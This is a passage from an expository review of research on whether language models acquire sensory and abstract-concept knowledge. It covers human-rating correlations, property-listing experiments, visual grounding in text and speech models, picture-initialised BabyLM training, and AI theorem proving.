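Ratings from two similar groups of people would correlate at about 0.87 over all the scales, so the best model is within about 0.1 of human agreement. Large models rate sensory properties well and small ones rate them badly, but large models are little better than small ones at rating self-motion. Only one scale here covers movement, so the evidence for that weakness is limited, though it fits what Xu and colleagues found. Qwen3 8B is the most informative model in the table because it learned from text alone, yet rates colour, taste, touch, shape and sound nearly as well as the leading models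 do.

A model can also improve sharply at these ratings without any new contact with the world. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings. Before this training, its visual ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's. Afterwards, its ratings of a separate set of English words correlated above 0.8 with people's for seven of the eleven senses and kinds of movement. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's ratings of English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also got better at rating movement.

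The model may have acquired sensory knowledge from the people whose ratings it copied, or it may already have had that knowledge and learned how people use the scale. The transfer from Dutch to English and from the senses to movement fits the second explanation, because the Dutch ratings contained no direct information about movement. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings hardly improved. Either way, a low score on such a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

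### Listing what comes to mind

In a rating task, researchers specify which property the model should judge. In the other part of their study, Chlapanis and colleagues let the models choose what to mention. They repeated a 2018 experiment by Harpaintner and colleagues, in which people listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 296 abstract German nouns. The 21 models did the same for English translations of 293 of the nouns. The instructions include the example "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". These illustrate the four categories the researchers used to sort all the answers: things people can sense or do, social situations, inner states and emotions, and verbal associations.

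The last column of the table shows how well each model matched people word by word. The researchers calculated a correlation for each of the four categories and averaged them. If people mention feelings often for "grief" and rarely for "theory", a model with the same pattern would correlate well with them on that category, even if it mentioned half as many feelings overall.

| | Inner states and emotions | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
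|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The models gave too few feelings and too many associations, and gave both for the wrong words. The best of the 21, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

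The ceiling of 0.97 may be too high a standard for the models, because it estimates how well two groups of people in the original study would agree, whereas the models answered about translated words and another language model sorted their answers. The sorting doesn't seem to matter much, since the correlations hardly changed when two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand. Translation can't be the main problem either, because the best model also fell far short in a second experiment, which was based on a study with English instructions. The models gave five clues from which a partner could guess each of 235 abstract words, and the best model reached 0.37, against a human ceiling of 0.92.

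Chlapanis and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. Asking for 12 properties instead of four changed little. Telling the models to recall personal experiences of the thing made their answers less like people's, perhaps because they had none. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's.

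Part of the gap seems to come from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Given the same prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 before that training and 0.36 after it, and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 before and 0.37 after. The limit of 0.38 therefore applies to assistants, not to language models in general. The earlier versions also mentioned more feelings, though still fewer than people did. But they needed extra examples to do the task at all, and the choice of examples could shift their answers by several percentage points.

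The models seem to have much of the information about feelings that people use when they list a word's properties, but they leave it out of their own lists. The text they learn from is full of other people's feelings, and their ratings are good on the scales for emotion, morality and thought. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, they reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling when they rated the words and 32 per cent when they listed properties. People also give feelings less prominence in some kinds of writing, such as an encyclopedia entry on justice, which would mention courts before anger. The omission is therefore probably not explained just by the models having no feelings to report.

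The researchers found some traces of this information inside two Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that are easier to interpret. For most of the scales, the activity of the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to inner states, the smaller Gemma model listed inner states about nine percentage points more often. They rightly treat these results as exploratory, because they chose the best match from many features and tested only one family of models.

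### Whether abstract words are the easy case

The two studies seem to disagree, but they sorted different things. Xu and colleagues sorted questions into sensory and non-sensory, and their results suggest that models learn most of what they need for abstract matters from text but remain weak on concrete ones. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted words into concrete and abstract, and in their listing experiments models do worst on the abstract words.

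| Word | Non-sensory question | Sensory question |
|---|---|---|
| flower | How pleasant is it? | How far do people experience it by smelling? |
| justice | How pleasant is it? | How far do people experience it by hearing? |

Xu and colleagues found a difference between the two columns. They compared the rows by sorting the words into groups of 100, from least to most concrete, and found no overall effect of concreteness on how well the models matched people. The models seemed to do somewhat better on the sensory questions when the word was concrete, which is the reverse of what one might expect from a learner without senses.

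The rating task in the 2026 study gave the same result. The models reached 72 per cent of the human ceiling both on all 751 nouns and on the more abstract half. The difference between concrete and abstract words appears only when the task leaves open what to mention. The second listing experiment included 119 concrete words, and all 21 models gave answers closer to people's on these (0.36 to 0.53) than on the abstract words (0.18 to 0.37).

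Even for concrete words, 0.53 is far below the human ceiling of 0.92, so Chlapanis and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. An earlier study by Suresh and colleagues (2023), discussed in the AI Alignment Forum post *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, found a related weakness using only concrete concepts, namely tools, reptiles and amphibians. They concluded that people's conceptual structure is coherent and that language models' is not.

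These results fit poorly with the idea that people learn perceptible words through the senses and imperceptible ones mainly through language. If that were right, a learner with an enormous amount of language should list humanlike properties for "justice" more readily than for "table", but the models did the opposite. The results fit better with Ponari and colleagues' proposal that feelings help people learn abstract words, because the models leave out feelings. However, adults may have started associating "justice" with feelings long after they learned the word.

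### What images add

Most leading models now learn from images as well as text, and they have no text-only versions to compare them with. Xu and colleagues settled for comparing each company's older text-only model with its newer one. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that are closely tied to vision, such as how easily a word brings an image to mind. How closely a scale was tied to vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

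But the newer models differed from the older ones in more than images, and the companies have published little about how they trained them. The two Qwen3 models in the earlier table show the opposite pattern, with the text-only version rating sensory properties much better than the version with images, though they may differ in other ways too. Small models that researchers train themselves provide clearer evidence. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if models with and without perceptual input represent concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question being studied. If they differ, human data can show which is the better model of people.

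*Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* reports that three established ways of training on images and text produced models that learned word meanings less efficiently than text-only models. The paper's own method trains a small version of GPT-2 to predict the next word and, at the same time, to match each word in a caption to the right picture from a batch. The matching uses only the model's first layer, where a word's representation still contains little information about the rest of the sentence.

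This lowered the model's perplexity on ordinary text modestly, by about 5 per cent. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so the drop is like going from 100 words to 95. The paper also compared the models with people's judgements of how closely pairs of words are related. The text-only model matched these judgements equally well for concrete and abstract words, while the model with images matched them better for concrete words than for abstract ones. In this test, at least, the advantage for concrete words came from the images, as Paivio's dual-coding theory would predict.

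*The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) complicates this by comparing text and speech models. It studied BERT, which learned from written text, and wav2vec2, which learned from recorded speech, along with a version of each that had added visual training. The researchers chose six groups of concrete words, such as vegetables and musical instruments, and three groups of abstract words: financial terms, emotions, and ethical or legal terms such as "justice" and "honesty". They measured how tightly each group clustered inside the models. A score of 1 means perfectly separate clusters, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

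| Model | Concrete groups | Abstract groups |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| BERT with images | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| wav2vec2, speech only | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| wav2vec2 with images | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Training with images improved the text model almost as much for abstract groups as for concrete ones, but made the speech model much worse at both. Sauter and colleagues suggest that visual training can sharpen categories of meaning only in a model that already represents meaning prominently. A speech model mostly represents how words sound, and images seem instead to have helped it recognise the same word in different recordings.

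BERT had an advantage for concrete groups before it received any images, so pictures can't be the only source of it. Perhaps the names of vegetables appear in more similar sentences than financial terms do. There were only three abstract groups. The researchers also used the group labels to find the dimensions along which they measured clustering, so the scores show that the information was available in the models, but not that the models would have sorted the words this way without the labels.

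Visual training can also make a model better or worse overall, which could be mistaken for a change in what it knows. To control for this, Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023), in *Grounded and Well-rounded*, trained hundreds of small models to write English captions for short videos and compared only those with equal accuracy. Some models worked from the video, some from another English caption and some from a Chinese one. Models with the same kind of input made more similar predictions than models with different kinds. Those that worked from video separated the 1,000 most concrete words in Brysbaert and colleagues' ratings from the 1,000 most abstract slightly better in their first layer and slightly worse in their last. These differences were reliable but tiny, about 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. Mickus and colleagues remark that concreteness is not the most important factor in how such models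 represent words.

All these models received far tidier input than a child does, because captions describe the picture they come with. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on video from a camera on one child's head and the speech the child heard. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* describes the model as good at matching words to what they name in that child's own experience, and modestly successful with pictures from elsewhere. So a learner with no built-in knowledge of particular words can begin to learn concrete ones from one child's messy experience. The test can't show whether it can do the same for "justice", because the test involves finding the thing a word names.

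### Starting a model from pictures

A language model normally begins with a list of random numbers for each word. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) replaced many of these lists with numbers taken from pictures, then trained the model on about 10 million words of text in the usual way. The name refers to Augustine, who wrote in his *Confessions* that he learned to speak by noticing which things his elders named. Wittgenstein objected that a child can't understand pointing unless she already divides the scene into objects and properties. Bylinina's model doesn't need to divide the scene itself, because people had already marked the region of each picture that a word describes.

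For "banana", the procedure collects every marked region with that label, turns each into a list of numbers with a vision model trained without any text, and averages the lists. Words that never label a region keep their random starting values. Nothing else in the training changes, and the language model receives no more pictures.

The effects were small and mostly where one would expect them. Bylinina compared models that started from random numbers with nine versions combining three vision models and three vocabulary sizes. Accuracy on questions about the properties of objects rose in all nine versions, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Scores on grammar did not change consistently, and scores fell slightly on tests of keeping track of objects in a story and of spatial and social knowledge. On a purpose-built test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to "A cucumber is green"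 than to "A dune is green", the gain was between two and three points in each of three runs.

This test doesn't show that the model learned more about the particular words that started from pictures. Those words also tend to be common, and once Bylinina accounted for word frequency, pairs of nouns with a visual start gained no more than other pairs. Generating pictures for 1,155 more words didn't resolve the question, because the artificial pictures gave many words nearly identical numbers.

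Unexpectedly, the visual information lasted as a pattern of similarities between words. By the end of training, each word's list of numbers had moved almost completely away from its starting point, but words that had started out close together still tended to be close. The text-only model showed much less of this pattern.

Function words such as "the", "every" and "three" also received a visual start, because they appear in captions. The model kept the visual arrangement of these words at least as well as that of concrete words, even though each starting point was an average of thousands of unrelated scenes. It also predicted function words better than the text-only model did, with an average improvement equivalent to giving the correct word about 8 per cent more probability. However, it did slightly worse on grammar tests where the choice depended on an abstract word.

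Bylinina takes the better predictions as a sign that pointing contributes more to language than one might think. But the pictures may instead have given the model distributional information, about which words people use together. If a caption calls part of a picture "three dogs", the same region contributes to the numbers for both "three" and "dogs". Giving function words the averages of randomly chosen regions would help to distinguish these explanations. Scores on the questions about number rose by 6.5 points on average, which would make sense if quantity is visible, but only six of the nine versions improved.

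### Proving theorems

None of these tests requires a model to do much with an abstract concept, but mathematics does. As of late 2026, AI models have proved major open theorems. Proving a theorem requires a model to reason about things nobody can see, apply definitions to new cases and ignore the properties of an object that don't matter to the argument. A computer can check each step of a proof, so judging whether it is correct doesn't depend on how generously someone reads it.

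This is strong evidence against the claim that a learner needs its own eyes and hands to reason well about things that can't be perceived. Leading models have also learned from images, so they are not strictly without perception. But they have never counted apples or walked around a triangle, and ordinary photographs seem unlikely to supply what a proof about prime numbers needs. Harnad could still say that the proof has meaning only for the mathematicians who read it, but his objection would then be about understanding rather than what a learner without a body can do.

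The results are much weaker evidence about whether abstract concepts need bodily experience somewhere in their history. The models learned from text written by people with bodies. People counted sheep and measured fields before they had number theory, and mathematicians still use spatial words such as "neighbourhood", "limit" and "bounded". Xu and colleagues mention the suggestion that language acts as a surrogate body for a model, because it carries what its writers saw and did. A model might learn to reason about mathematical neighbourhoods only because people who had lived in real ones first worked out which properties were worth keeping. Chalmers's pure thinker also does mathematics, but without learning from people who have bodies.

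Mathematics is also unusually easy to learn from text, because people have written down the definitions and rules of inference that settle whether a step is correct. There are no such rules for whether "justice" should bring to mind a courtroom or a feeling of anger. In the listing experiments, models with stronger general abilities were no closer to people than weaker ones, so skill at formal reasoning doesn't seem to produce humanlike associations.

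This doesn't mean that a child could do without experience. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text GPT-3 was trained on. They conclude that text may in principle replace much of what the senses provide, but very inefficiently. A child who hears a few million words a year has far less language to make up for anything she can't see or touch.

A stricter test would give a system only formal rules, with no human writing, and see whether it singled out prime numbers as worth studying. This would remove most of the influence of writers' experience, although people would still have chosen the rules.
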